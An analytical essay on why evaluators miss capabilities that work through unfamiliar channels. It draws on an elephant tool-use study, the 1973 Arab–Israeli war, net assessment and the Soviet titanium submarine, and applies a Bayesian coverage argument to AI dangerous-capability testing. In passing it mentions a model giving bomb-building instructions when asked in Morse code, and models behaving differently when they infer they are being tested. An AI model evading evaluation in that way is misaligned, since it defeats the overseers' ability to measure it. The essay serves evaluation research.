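# Why evaluators underrate capabilities that operate through unfamiliar channels

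## How capabilities are assessed and what a negative result shows

Capability assessment means estimating what a state, a weapon or a machine can do, usually before it has done it. Intelligence agencies estimate how far a rival's missiles can fly and how well its army would fight. AI companies and government institutes test whether a new model could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon. Assessors in both fields tend to look for the means they already know can produce the effect. If a capability works by some other means, they can miss the evidence for it or dismiss it.

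Psychologists who study animals have run into the same difficulty, and one of their experiments shows it on a small scale.

### An elephant, some sticks and a cube

Elephants recognise themselves in mirrors, make tools and understand cooperation. Yet for a long time they did badly on tests of sudden problem-solving, like those in which Wolfgang Köhler's chimpanzees used boxes and sticks to reach bananas overhead. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011) tested three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington: two females, aged 33 and 61, and a seven-year-old male, Kandula. The team first put fruit on the far side of the bars of the indoor enclosure and gave the elephants bamboo sticks. None of them reached for the fruit with a stick, though they used the sticks to scratch themselves, beat the floors and walls, and pry at the doors.

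The researchers suspected that their set-up had caused the elephants to fail, so they moved the test outdoors. They hung a branch baited with fruit from a cable, out of trunk's reach, and left sticks and an object to stand on in the yard. Kandula got a plastic cube about 60 centimetres high, and the females got an aluminium tub of the same height. Keepers had trained all three elephants to stand on the tub for examinations, but nobody had taught them to move an object in order to stand on it.

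Kandula failed to get the food in the first six sessions, though sticks lay in the yard throughout the tests. He moved the cube in two of those sessions, but never towards the food. In the seventh, he pulled the fruit off a branch within his reach but couldn't bring down the branch itself. He walked away, came back a minute later, rolled the cube under the cable, put his front feet on it and took the branch. The next day he used the cube nine times, both to get the bait and to reach blossoms on an overhanging tree. Later he fetched it from a walled passage where the experimenters had hidden it. When they replaced the cube with a tractor tyre, he rolled the tyre into place, and in a further round he balanced on a large ball.

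Foerder and colleagues think the sticks were a poor test because earlier experimenters had treated the trunk as if it were a primate's hand. A trunk does grip, but a foraging elephant also uses the tip to find food by smell and touch. To hold a stick, it curls the tip backwards and may close it, so the stick extends its reach but shuts off the senses that guide it to the fruit. A cube avoids this problem because it brings the open tip up to the food. This account fits observations of elephants elsewhere, which use tools mostly on their skin. An extensive review found only one case of an elephant getting food with a tool held in its trunk.

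The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, and only one of the three elephants solved the problem. The team leaves open whether Kandula showed "insight". *The irreconcilability of insight*, a review of such studies, collects definitions that range from a sudden new performance to the spontaneous joining of behaviours the animal had already learned. This dispute doesn't matter much for assessing a capability, because Kandula could get the fruit under any of these definitions, and a test with only sticks would not have shown that.

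### The terms

From here on, a *capability* means what a state, a weapon or an AI system can bring about under stated conditions, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field that drew on more than 100 experts, defines the word in much the same way and also ties it to specific conditions. A *channel* is the means by which a capability produces its effect, such as a physical process, a tool, a conversation or the joint work of many AI systems. The stick and the cube were two channels for reaching the same fruit. An *affordance* is an action that the setting lets a system take. Kandula could use a platform in the outdoor yard but not in the indoor test. For an AI model, typical affordances are running code and sending messages.

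*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could bring down civilisation, distinguishes capability from inclination, because showing that a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt it. Conversely, a system that does not attempt a task may still be able to complete it.

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from an international conference on AI safety, lists the usual subjects: knowledge useful for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, psychological manipulation, AI research itself, and acting without supervision. Such tests need *elicitation*, the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance through instructions, tools, training or computing time. Moving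 the elephants outdoors and giving them something to stand on was also a form of elicitation. For AI models, elicitation often means building a *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps is an *agent*. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, notes that models that fail without tools or a scaffold often succeed with better elicitation.

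*Mirror-imaging*, a term from intelligence work, means assuming that others will solve a problem, or weigh its downsides, as the assessor would. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) describes how it spoils exercises in which officials play the part of a rival. Players who lack detailed knowledge of the rival's outlook end up acting as they themselves would. The experimenters who gave elephants a stick made a similar assumption, since using a stick is how a primate would solve the problem.

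### From observation to estimate

Assessors estimate a capability in roughly four steps. They choose indicators, search for them, interpret what they find, and draw a conclusion. They can overlook an unfamiliar channel at any step, and the later steps seldom correct the omission.

Evaluators choose indicators by asking what they would expect to see if the capability were there, and their answer nearly always comes from known examples. Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”*, describes a "streetlight effect" in which an intelligence service asks its collectors for information on the threats it knows about, receives it, and grows more confident that it has been looking in the right place. Bar, a former senior officer in Israeli intelligence, gives the attacks of September 11, 2001 as an example of what this approach can miss, since American intelligence requirements did not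 include hijacked airliners as weapons. AI evaluators run the same risk when they list threat scenarios and build one test for each.

A search is limited by its setting, instruments and duration. The setting may lack the affordance that the channel requires, as the indoor enclosure did. The search may also be too short. Had the zoo experiment ended after six sessions, it would have recorded no success for Kandula, even with the cube in the yard. Or the searchers may ask in only one form. Song and colleagues mention an AI system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after the system's release.

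Interpretation is harder to get right, because people can have the evidence and not recognize what it shows. In his very first session, Kandula rolled the cube to a wall, away from the food, and briefly stood on it. He had shown both halves of the solution six sessions before he solved the problem, but only a remarkable observer would have put them together. People's prior beliefs about what is feasible also determine how they interpret a clue. Bar writes that Japan's wartime leaders knew of the science behind the atomic bomb but judged the weapon infeasible.

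People who interpret a negative result can also try to explain why the capability is absent. Before the cube experiment, some researchers had attributed elephants' poor scores to slower processing in the brain, caused by larger, more thinly spread nerve cells and perhaps longer connections. If Foerder and colleagues are right about the trunk, the tests themselves had helped produce the deficit these researchers were trying to explain.

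At the last step of an assessment, evaluators may go from "we did not find it" to "the system cannot do it". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) rejects this inference because a failure in performance does not necessarily mean that the underlying competence is absent. But it would be just as wrong to treat every failure as uninformative. A thorough search that finds nothing should substantially lower an assessor's estimate of the probability that the capability exists, by an amount that can be calculated with elementary probability.

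### What a negative result is worth

A *negative result* means that a test or search did not find the capability it looked for. Its strength as evidence depends on how likely the test or search was to miss the capability if it existed.

Let *p* be the assessor's probability, before testing, that the capability exists. Let *c* be the *coverage*, the probability that the capability, if present, works through a channel the tests examine. Let *s* be the *sensitivity*, the probability that the tests detect a capability that works through a channel they examine. Assume also that the tests never give a positive result when the capability is absent.

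If the capability exists, the test finds it only when the channel is one of those examined and the test then succeeds, which has probability *cs*. It misses with probability 1 − *cs*. If the capability does not exist, the result is certain to be negative. The overall probability of a negative result is therefore *p*(1 − *cs*) + (1 − *p*), which simplifies to 1 − *pcs*. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the capability exists after a negative result:

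*p*(1 − *cs*) / (1 − *pcs*)

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 AI models have some dangerous capability, so *p* is 0.3. In half of those 300, the capability works through channels the evaluators examine, and the test catches 90% of the capabilities that use those channels. It flags 135 models. The other 165 capable models pass along with the 700 harmless ones, so 165 of the 865 clean results, or 19%, are wrong. If the test had covered every channel, only 30 capable models would have passed, and about 4% of clean results would be wrong.

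| Coverage *c* | Sensitivity *s* | Probability after a negative result (*p* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 18% |
| 0 | any | 30% |

In the rows for a coverage of one half, raising the sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the test's misses on the channels it examines by a factor of ten, but lowers the final probability by only about one percentage point. That improvement may be very expensive, and even a perfect test would gain almost nothing more. A negative result multiplies the odds that the capability exists by 1 − *cs*, and *cs* can never exceed *c*, so a test that covers half the channels can at best halve those odds. Extending the original test to nine tenths of the channels, with sensitivity still at 0.9, lowers the probability from 19% to 8%.

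The same thing happens when evaluators run more tests of a familiar kind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a model with a given rate of harmful answers would produce none on a set of prompts. At a true rate of one in a thousand, a model passes 520 independent prompts 59% of the time and 5,000 prompts less than 1% of the time, which correspond to sensitivities of about 0.41 and 0.99. With full coverage and *p* at 0.3, the larger test reduces the probability after a clean result from 20% to 0.3%. With coverage of one half, it reduces the probability only from 25% to 18%. Most of the doubt remains despite nearly ten times as many prompts, because the added prompts have the same blind spot as the earlier ones.

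The final probability also never rises above *p*. A search that could not have detected the capability leaves the estimate unchanged. Missing evidence cannot by itself raise the estimate, though some assessors who overrated their rivals treated it as if it could. The starting estimate also matters. If *p* is 0.01, coverage is one half and sensitivity is 0.9, a negative result leaves a probability of about half a percent, which an assessor might reasonably accept for all but the worst harms.

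### Why coverage is hard to know

Assessors can, at least in principle, measure a test's sensitivity by running it on known positive cases and counting how often it detects them. Kaur calls for running the procedure on a reference model known to have the capability and publishing how often it succeeds. Laboratories routinely build such reference models, Kaur writes, but almost none report the rate. This rate will overstate the procedure's sensitivity if the model under test behaves differently when it infers that someone is testing it.

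The zoo experiment contains a check of this sort. Observers had seen the younger female, Kandula's mother, move objects and stand on them to reach things several times in her adolescence. She never did this in the yard, even with a suitable tub in front of her. She may have lost the ability or the interest. If she still had the ability, the test covered the right channel but failed to detect it. That would be a failure of sensitivity, whereas the indoor test with sticks failed on coverage.

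No comparable check exists for coverage as a whole. Evaluators build known positive cases to work through channels they already know. Measuring what share of the possible channels a set of tests examines would require a list of all of them, including those nobody has thought of. Kaur gives a mathematical version of this argument. A clean result on prompts drawn from one distribution sets no upper limit on harm under another unless the evaluator adds an assumption linking the two, because all the harm could come from prompts that the test almost never samples but real users send constantly.

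Kaur also compared prompts from two widely used safety benchmarks with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. On one similarity scale, the benchmarks scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the queries. The gap is real, but the queries came from ordinary use, so they can't show how far the benchmarks are from what a determined attacker would type. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow that comparison.

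So an assessor's figure for coverage is mostly a judgement, based on the same experience that produced the list of channels. An assessor who doesn't know about a channel will leave it off the list and also overlook it when judging how complete the list is. Someone who assumes coverage is complete when it is really one half will report 4% where the evidence supports 19%. Two teams that search independently and compare their findings can roughly estimate how many channels each has missed, but not how many both have missed.

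Official documents on AI testing accept the limitation in general terms. Song and colleagues write that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Bengio and colleagues write that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a system may fail, because people use these systems in so many ways. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden capability exists.

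### Surprise about means and surprise about intentions

A government can correctly assess what a rival can do and still misjudge what it will choose to do. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States already knew that the Soviet Union had nuclear missiles but was surprised that Moscow dared to put them in Cuba. Their paper also examines the 2025 release of the Chinese AI model DeepSeek R1, which was more a surprise about means. American policymakers knew China's goal but had assumed that it couldn't get there without the most advanced chips, and had not considered that its engineers might tailor their software closely to the hardware they had. Most AI researchers, who read the Chinese papers, were not shocked.

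Technological surprise can also come through a familiar channel. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study for the US Army, distinguishes major breakthroughs, secret progress that comes to light, progress that arrives early, and existing means put to new uses. Unfamiliar channels appear mostly in breakthroughs and new uses. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in August 1949, surprised American intelligence by coming sooner than expected, but it worked by a process that American physicists had mastered first.

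## Net assessment and the 1973 Arab–Israeli war

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. In the first days Egyptian infantry with guided missiles stopped Israeli tanks, while a belt of air-defence missiles along the Suez Canal kept Israeli aircraft from supporting them. Israeli commanders knew that Egypt had these weapons but underrated what they could do together. In 1966 the American analyst Andrew Marshall had described habits that lead military organisations into this kind of error. He became head of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment on 18 October 1973, during the war, and the office soon began to study the conflict.

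### Why a count of forces is not an estimate of power

Marshall (1966), then at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, argued in *Problems of Estimating Military Power* that nobody can estimate a country's military power by examining that country alone. People often said that American forces were more powerful in 1966 than in 1960, but Marshall wasn't sure what this meant, since other countries' forces had grown too. He took power to be what one country's forces can do against another's in a particular situation, which depends partly on geography, bases and supply lines. He also doubted that countries can be ranked consistently by power, since A may be stronger than B, and B stronger than C, without A being stronger than C.

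One approach he liked used a map of Asia. Analysts drew lines to show how far inland the United States and China could each keep a given number of units supplied. Contrary to what many people assumed, the two countries came out equal rather deep inside the continent, even in difficult areas such as India's northern border, a result that a count of divisions would not have shown.

Most published comparisons were counts of this kind. They listed men under arms, divisions, bombers, ships and budgets, and left the reader to guess how a battle would go. Marshall accepted these figures as inputs to an estimate but called the tables "an evasion of the problem". A list of an AI model's test scores similarly leaves the reader to guess how the model will perform in use. In 1940 Germany quickly defeated French and British forces that were roughly its equal in numbers and equipment, although readers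 tend to expect an even fight when they see equal totals. Skypek (2010), in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, adds that the Allies had more forces overall but fewer in the sector where the Germans broke through. He also notes that the side with more forces has won most wars, so the counts are still somewhat informative.

Planners also had a habit that Marshall called the "symmetry syndrome". When an opponent bought bombers, they tended to buy more bombers instead of more air defences. This spared them from working out how a battle between unlike forces would go, and left them free to focus on peacetime concerns such as budgets and officers' careers. Marshall admitted in a footnote that he might be exaggerating, but he saw the same habit in diplomacy. At a 1958 conference on preventing surprise attack, the Soviet side worried most about ground forces and the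 Western side about missiles and bombers, and each tried to persuade the other to share its concern. Nobody proposed the obvious trade, in which the Soviets would watch Western armies and the West would watch Soviet missiles.

The last part of the paper concerns how organisations make choices. Marshall and a colleague, Joseph Loftus, had reconstructed the growth of Soviet forces since the Second World War and found that Soviet weapons could not be explained as the work of a single rational planner with a clear doctrine, which was how outside analysts usually explained them. Drawing on studies of business firms, Marshall suggested that large bureaucracies choose from a short list drawn up at lower levels, and may take the first option that seems good enough. They learn from experience, but often generalise from one especially pleasant or unpleasant episode. Later they simplify their decisions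 by ruling out some alternatives as infeasible, and treat that episode as proof.

Marshall was writing about how organisations choose their own weapons, but those choices also affect how they judge rivals. An organisation that has ruled out a method for itself is unlikely to look for it in a rival.

### What each side learned from 1967

In the war of June 1967, Israel took the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria within six days. On the first morning, its air force destroyed the Egyptian and Syrian air forces, mostly on the ground. Its tanks, attacking without infantry, broke through Egyptian positions whose defenders had few weapons that could stop a tank at close range.

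The CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975, declassified 2012) describes the lessons each side drew from this victory. Israel's command concluded that its forces needed little change. It spent most of its money on aircraft, which it expected to defend the country, strike deep targets and serve as "flying artillery" for the army. The army therefore bought few guns of its own. Ben-Horin and Posen's *Israel's Strategic Doctrine* (1981) likewise describes a doctrine of swift offensives with a special role for aircraft and armour.

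Israel let the Arab advantage in tanks grow from 1.2 to 1 in 1967 to 2 to 1 in 1973 instead of simply matching its neighbours type for type, apparently because it trusted its crews and pilots to make up the difference. Marshall's point about pleasant episodes fits Israel better than his point about symmetry.

Egypt's planners started from their forces' weaknesses. They needed to neutralise the Israeli air force and find weapons that poorly trained troops could use against Israel's long-range tank gunnery. They also knew that their soldiers fought best from prepared positions. So they planned to cross the canal, seize a strip eight to ten kilometres deep and defend it. They would counter aircraft mainly with ground-based missiles and guns, and tanks with infantry.

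### What the assessors knew

Egypt hid little of this. Soviet crews brought SA-3 air-defence missiles to the country in 1970, and Egyptian soldiers fired early shoulder-launched SA-7s at Israeli aircraft that year. The air-defence system behind the canal was essentially complete by early 1971, though the mobile SA-6 came later. Israel also had experience of guided anti-tank missiles. It had owned the French SS-11, which an operator steers by wire, but had apparently retired it before the war.

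By the end of 1971 Israel knew how Egypt would cross the Suez Canal, and it had film of Egyptian troops rehearsing with boats and a floating bridge. That December, Israeli observers watched Egyptians cut through a mock sand wall with water hoses, a method an Egyptian engineer had taken from the construction of the Aswan High Dam. Israel had built a real sand wall, about 50 feet high, along its bank of the canal and expected it to delay heavy equipment for six to eight hours. The observers didn't conclude that Egypt would use hoses in an actual attack. In October 1973 the hoses opened gaps in the northern part of the wall, where the sand was looser, within two to three hours.

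Israeli commanders expected Egypt to cross the Suez Canal at one or a few places. Troops in the Bar Lev Line, a string of small forts along the canal, would report the crossing points, and aircraft and tanks would contain the crossings until the reserves arrived. The commanders also expected tanks to beat infantry without help, as they had in 1967. According to the CIA, Israelis had gradually convinced themselves that Egypt could not win and so would not attack. They therefore misjudged Egypt's intentions partly because they had misjudged its capability.

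American intelligence had estimated that both Arab armies were weak in command, control, training and maintenance. These weaknesses appeared only after the opening phase, which Egypt had rehearsed as a fixed sequence so that its troops would need little direction from above. The estimate of the Egyptian army's general competence was accurate, but it was a poor guide to what the army could do for three days under a plan designed around its weaknesses.

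### How the weapons worked together

Egypt's air-defence weapons covered one another's gaps. The SA-2 reached above 60,000 feet, while guns and the SA-7 threatened low-flying aircraft. The systems used so many different radio bands that no fighter could carry enough equipment to jam them all, and Israel had no jammer for the SA-6 or SA-7. Pilots who stayed above 10,000 feet were out of reach of the guns and had time to dodge an SA-6, but they bombed much less accurately from that height while making evasive turns.

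The anti-tank weapons covered one another in a similar way. Israeli tank guns were effective to about 3,000 metres, and the RPG-7, an unguided rocket fired from the shoulder, reached only a few hundred. The Sagger, a wire-guided missile that two men could carry, covered the distances in between. It had serious drawbacks. It took 20 to 30 seconds to reach its maximum range, the operator had to steer it all the way, and it could not hit a target that was too close. But a tank that got inside the Sagger's minimum range would face RPG-7 fire.

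The anti-tank and air-defence weapons also protected each other. Gunfire at the launch point could make a Sagger operator lose control of the missile, so artillery or low-flying aircraft would have worked well against the missile teams. Israel had little artillery because it had given that job to its air force, and the air-defence missiles kept the air force from doing it. The infantry, in turn, kept Israeli tanks away from the canal, the bridges and the missile batteries behind them. Air-defence coverage extended at least 15 nautical miles (28 kilometres) beyond the canal, so the strip Egypt meant to hold lay well within it.

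The attack began with about 2,000 artillery pieces firing on Israeli positions. Infantry then crossed in rubber boats, in 12 waves 15 minutes apart. The first groups carried Sagger missiles and RPG-7s inland and set ambushes for the tanks they expected. More missile teams fired from tall earth mounds on the Egyptian bank, which had previously looked like observation posts. Egypt's planners also counted on Israel's rule of never leaving its wounded or dead behind. Small groups of Israeli tanks set out to relieve the Bar Lev forts, and Egyptian teams were waiting for them.

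### What the losses show

Israel began the war with about 250 tanks in Sinai. Within 24 hours 150 to 160 of them were out of action, though crews returned many to service within hours or days. One brigade went from 50 tanks to 11. On 8 October a newly arrived reserve division attacked towards the canal, and the Egyptians drove it back with the heaviest anti-tank missile fire of the war.

Israeli aircraft attacked the bridges for four days without seriously slowing the traffic across them. In that time Israel flew 1,897 missions on the Egyptian front and lost 32 aircraft, a loss rate of 1.7% per mission. After Israel gave up attacking the bridges, the rate fell to 0.3%. Over the whole war, Israel lost 51 aircraft on the Egyptian front and 51 on the Syrian front.

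In 1973 Israel lost aircraft on the Egyptian front at less than half its 1967 rate, even though Egypt had more than six times as many air-defence missiles. Judging by aircraft shot down, the CIA called the Egyptian performance "dismal". But Egypt had built the system to protect its army, and the agency thought it did this with considerable success. The bridges stayed in use, and Israeli pilots almost entirely gave up napalm and strafing, which would have been extremely effective against the crowded bridgeheads but required long, low approaches. Counting aircraft losses would have missed most of this effect, which was to make Israel forgo attacks or carry them out badly.

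The anti-tank missiles gained an exaggerated reputation after the war. Other tanks had hit at least 75% of the Israeli tanks destroyed. In a sample of 119 disabled Israeli tanks, Sagger missiles had certainly destroyed 8 and might have destroyed another 29. The sample probably understates the missiles' effect because it leaves out tanks that Egypt captured and tanks that Israel repaired. The CIA still considered the missiles the main cause of Israeli losses in the first two or three days. Observers of those days assumed that the rest of the war had gone the same way.

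Surprise also contributed to the early losses. Israel had delayed its mobilisation, and the commander in Sinai moved his tanks forward too late. An Israeli inquiry censured him, finding that more tanks in the right places might have stopped or severely disrupted the crossing. But surprise can't explain all the losses, because Israel's attack on 8 October failed two days after the war had begun. Surprise still had some effect by then, as the reserve divisions had rushed to the front without their artillery, which could have helped against the missile teams.

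The Israelis adapted within days. They posted one tank in each formation to watch for launches, fired at launch points, and sent infantry forward with the tanks. Where they could, they waited and shot at Egyptian armour from long range. When Egyptian tanks left their defensive line on 14 October, Israel destroyed more than 200 of them in a day. On the night of 15 October, Israeli troops began crossing the canal. Once across, they destroyed many of the missile batteries, which allowed Israeli aircraft to support them closely. The speed of this reversal is good evidence that Egypt's strength had depended on the combination. The reversal also fits Marshall's definition of power, since much the same two armies produced very different results when the situation changed.

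Israel's navy had prepared for unfamiliar weapons much better than the army had. In 1967 Egyptian boats had sunk an Israeli destroyer with Soviet Styx missiles. The navy decided that large ships could not survive against such boats and built small, fast missile boats of its own. Its missiles had at most half the range of the Styx, so its crews learned to survive the approach by firing clouds of radar-reflecting chaff and turning towards the incoming missile. In 1973 the Arab navies fired about 50 missiles, hit nothing and lost eight missile boats. The naval war had almost no effect on the outcome of the wider war, but it shows that an organisation can draw the right lesson from a loss.

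### What the Office of Net Assessment drew from the war

*Net assessment* compares two sides by how their forces would fare against each other in particular situations, rather than by counting them. In *Net Assessment*, Bracken (2006) likens the word "net" to its use in "net profit", which combines costs and revenues in one figure. Assessing the two sides separately had already misled American analysts in the 1950s. RAND badly overestimated the threat from Soviet bombers because the few officials who knew the bombers' engines were unreliable could not tell RAND's analysts.

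Skypek describes four elements of the method. Assessors follow long-term trends, study each side's doctrine, look for asymmetries, and test their ideas in scenarios, often through war games with a team for each side. One purpose of the games is to guard against mirror-imaging, though they don't do so reliably. Assessors are supposed to diagnose a competition and leave recommendations to others.

The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, wanted a thorough study of the 1973 war, and Marshall convened a steering group on 2 November. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Net Assessment* (1973), a record of that meeting, lists the questions of how units had fared against the new Soviet missiles, why particular weapons had done better or worse than expected, how closely the Arab armies resembled the Soviet armies in Europe, and whether either side had adapted during the war and whether this had affected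 later battles. The office later commissioned outside work, including the Dupuy Institute's *The Middle East War of October 1973 in Historical Perspective* (1976), a 190-page study of how combat performance related to training, organisation and doctrine.

*Yoda in the Pentagon*, Zachary Shore's 2011 article in Armed Forces Journal, describes what Marshall concluded. On the Golan front, Syria began with 1,400 tanks against Israel's 177, a ratio of 8 to 1. Israel stopped the attack within 24 hours and had defeated it by the end of the third day. Anyone who relied on the tank ratio would have overrated the attacker and expected Syria to win. At the canal, Israeli commanders had instead underrated the attacker.

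Marshall's team found much of the explanation in repair. Egypt had no effective way to repair damaged tanks in battle and used them only until something broke. Israeli technicians repaired tanks quickly, and on average an Israeli tank returned to battle three times. Marshall told Shore that Israel "also dominated the battlefield, making recovery possible". Repair therefore also depended on the opponent, because crews can recover a damaged tank only if their side holds the ground where it stopped.

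If each of the 177 Israeli tanks on the Golan had fought once and then returned three times, they would have entered battle 708 times. Against 1,400 Syrian tanks that each fought once, Syria's advantage would fall from about 8 to 1 to about 2 to 1, which is still large. This is only a rough illustration, because the average of three returns per tank is for Israeli tanks in general. The CIA put more weight on Syria's poor command and lack of infantry support for its tanks, and on the small Israeli units that held on and the reserves that reached the front quickly.

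The office then looked for the same weakness in Soviet forces. It found that most Soviet conscripts had little technical training and that units usually sent broken parts back to a depot or factory. The Soviet air force bought six engines for every engine position on its aircraft, compared with one and a quarter for the United States. Marshall's analysts concluded that a long war would favour the United States. NATO and the Soviet Union never fought one, so this conclusion remains untested.

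### The critics

Outsiders can check little of the office's work. The National Interest's *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* (2014), a hostile review of an admiring book, counts roughly 25 net assessments over four decades, of which the government had declassified only one. Andrew Krepinevich and Barry Watts, who wrote the book, were Marshall's protégés. His office reportedly gave their research centre almost $3 million a year, about 40% of the centre's budget.

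Marshall's publicly known judgements are disputed. He told Armed Forces Journal that in 1988 the CIA put the Soviet economy at about 60% of the American one, while his office put it at no more than a third. A review in The National Interest counters that CIA publications had dispelled fears of Soviet economic supremacy by the mid-1970s. It also cites a 1991 letter in which Marshall called the agency's estimates of Soviet defence costs a "major foundation" for some of his office's work. The review adds that Marshall wrongly believed the Soviet Union used its strategic resources more efficiently than the United States, and that he contributed to Team B, an outside panel that took a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies had.

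The reviewer also objects that Marshall treated Soviet weapons choices as a guide to Soviet aims, even though he had argued in the 1960s that internal politics drove those choices. If his earlier argument was right, the choices were weak evidence of hostile strategy. This criticism is fair, although a weapon can be dangerous whatever the reason for building it.

The method is also hard to test. Bracken calls net assessment a "practice", neither an art nor a science. Skypek, who thinks well of it, writes that it has no textbooks and that people learn it mostly by apprenticeship. He records that in 1973 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral Thomas Moorer, objected that the idea was ill-defined and that civilians should not assess military matters. The first objection has held up better than the second. Unlike a forecast with a number and a date, a list of asymmetries can seldom be shown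 to be wrong, especially when the assessor does not say how much each one matters.

Hindsight weakens the work on the 1973 war, because Marshall's team knew who had won before it began looking for reasons. Armies differ in hundreds of ways, and nothing in the published record shows that an assessor in September 1973 would have picked out tank repair. The case that the method could have exposed the danger at the canal is stronger. Israel already had most of Egypt's crossing plan and knew the weapons. A war game that sent unsupported tanks against missile teams, with the air force unable to help, would at least have raised the question of whether such an attack could succeed.

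Marshall ran the office from 1973 until he retired in 2015. Schutte (2015), in *Casting Net Assessment*, counts eight presidents and 13 defence secretaries in that time. In March 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to close the office and reassign its staff, and asked for a plan to rebuild it around his priorities.

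## The Soviet titanium submarine

Israel's commanders knew which weapons they faced in 1973, but American naval experts doubted for much of the 1970s that a Soviet titanium submarine could exist, even though pieces of one lay in the open at two shipyards.

In 1969 people walking along the Neva River in Leningrad saw a small, modern-looking submarine at the quay of the old Sudomekh shipyard. It seemed to have come out of a shed where the yard had built diesel submarines, so naval analysts took it for a new diesel model. It actually had a nuclear reactor and a titanium alloy hull. A later boat of the same class exceeded 40 knots underwater.

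*Unravelling a Cold War Mystery* (Thamm, 2007) is the fullest account of how American intelligence worked this out. Gerhardt Thamm, the naval intelligence analyst who took over the case in 1978, wrote the article for the CIA's classified journal in 1993. The agency released it in 2007.

### Shiny metal

The mistake about the engine didn't last long. Herb Lord, a senior submarine analyst experienced in reading photographs, watched the yard fit out the boat and concluded that it was nuclear. The CIA's *The Soviet Attack Submarine Force*, a secret memorandum from September 1971, supports his conclusion. The boat had spent about 18 months between two barges of the kind Soviet yards used to fit out nuclear attack submarines. The agency listed it as nuclear and thought its designers wanted it to dive deep and move fast. The agency estimated that the fastest submarine then in service, from another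 Soviet class, made about 32 knots. NATO named the new boat's class Alfa.

The hull took far longer. Near the assembly area, analysts noticed a section of pressure hull (the inner hull that keeps the sea out) that was "highly reflective". None of them had seen this before, because ordinary submarine steel turns dark, almost black, when left outdoors. Lord asked colleagues to send him every report of shiny or oddly coloured submarine parts. The reports grew more frequent, and some came from Severodvinsk, a yard far to the north connected to Leningrad by an inland waterway. He began to wonder whether both yards were building the same boat.

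He then went back through years of older material, including reports of changes to the outside of the assembly halls, strange parts in storage, unusual railway and tank cars, and rising production of titanium sponge, the porous raw form of the metal. He ruled out aluminium, stainless steel and glass fibre. That left titanium and several high-strength steels, but the steels would have darkened.

A 1971 CIA paper on Soviet shipbuilders' use of titanium supported Lord's view, concluding that after years of work they had learned to shape and weld thick plates of it. Some analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency also agreed with him. But Lord argued with the Navy's decision-makers for almost eight years without winning them over, then retired and died a few years later.

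### Why the experts said no

Thamm calls the sceptics' argument "totally reasonable". Welders have to shield a titanium joint from the air, usually with argon gas. The experts accepted that Soviet factories could weld small titanium parts for aircraft and missiles inside sealed chambers. But a section of submarine hull was much too big for such a chamber, and shipyards are dirty. So most of them thought welding a whole hull was impractical, and many thought it was impossible.

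The Soviet record also supported their view. Soviet yards improved proven designs a little at a time. They kept building submarines with double hulls long after the US Navy had found that a single hull gave more speed for the same power, and they kept the newest technology out of models they built in numbers. Analysts thought this was because the Soviet system punished failure, which gave designers little reason to take risks. They were at least partly right. Two designers lost their positions on the project, though it continued without them. The first lost his around 1963, after many delays, according to *Technical and Proliferation-Related Aspects of the Dismantlement of Russian Alfa-Class Nuclear Submarines* (Rawool-Sullivan, Moskowitz and Shelenkova, 2002). His successor lost his in 1974, after the first boat's reactor failed, according to *The Remarkable Alfa*, an unsigned history published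 by Weapons and Warfare.

For several years there was also little sign of a second boat. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1989) notes that between 1972 and 1979 the first Alfa must have looked like a one-off prototype. It had broken down on its trials, and parts of it sat on the quay at Sudomekh for years. An analyst could reasonably have accepted that the hull was titanium and still doubted that the Soviets would want to build another.

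The argument about welding was weaker than it looked because it treated the method used for small parts, welding in a sealed chamber, as a physical requirement. Hot titanium must be kept from air, but shielding the joint doesn't require enclosing the whole hull. A government that badly wanted the submarine could also change the shipyard to suit the metal, even though titanium cost three to five times as much as steel. According to Thamm, this would take a different manufacturing process, retrained workers and reconfigured halls, and Lord already had reports that the halls had changed.

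The metallurgists had good grounds for calling the work slow, difficult and expensive, but they treated an expense their own navy would not have accepted as a physical limit. British rocket specialists had made a similar mistake in 1943, when they doubted the German V-2 because they assumed it burned the solid fuel they used themselves. Nearly all the later reports on the Soviet yards mentioned trouble welding titanium. These reports confirmed that the work was difficult, but they were also evidence against the metallurgists' conclusion, because a yard working in steel would not have had that trouble.

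### Two panels and a very small crew

In 1978 the CIA brought together intelligence analysts, naval engineers, metallurgists and submarine designers to discuss the puzzle. The great majority accepted that the shiny objects were submarine components, and most were certain that they were not ordinary submarine steel. But many leading metallurgists still thought it probably impossible that Soviet yards could bend, shape and weld thick titanium plate.

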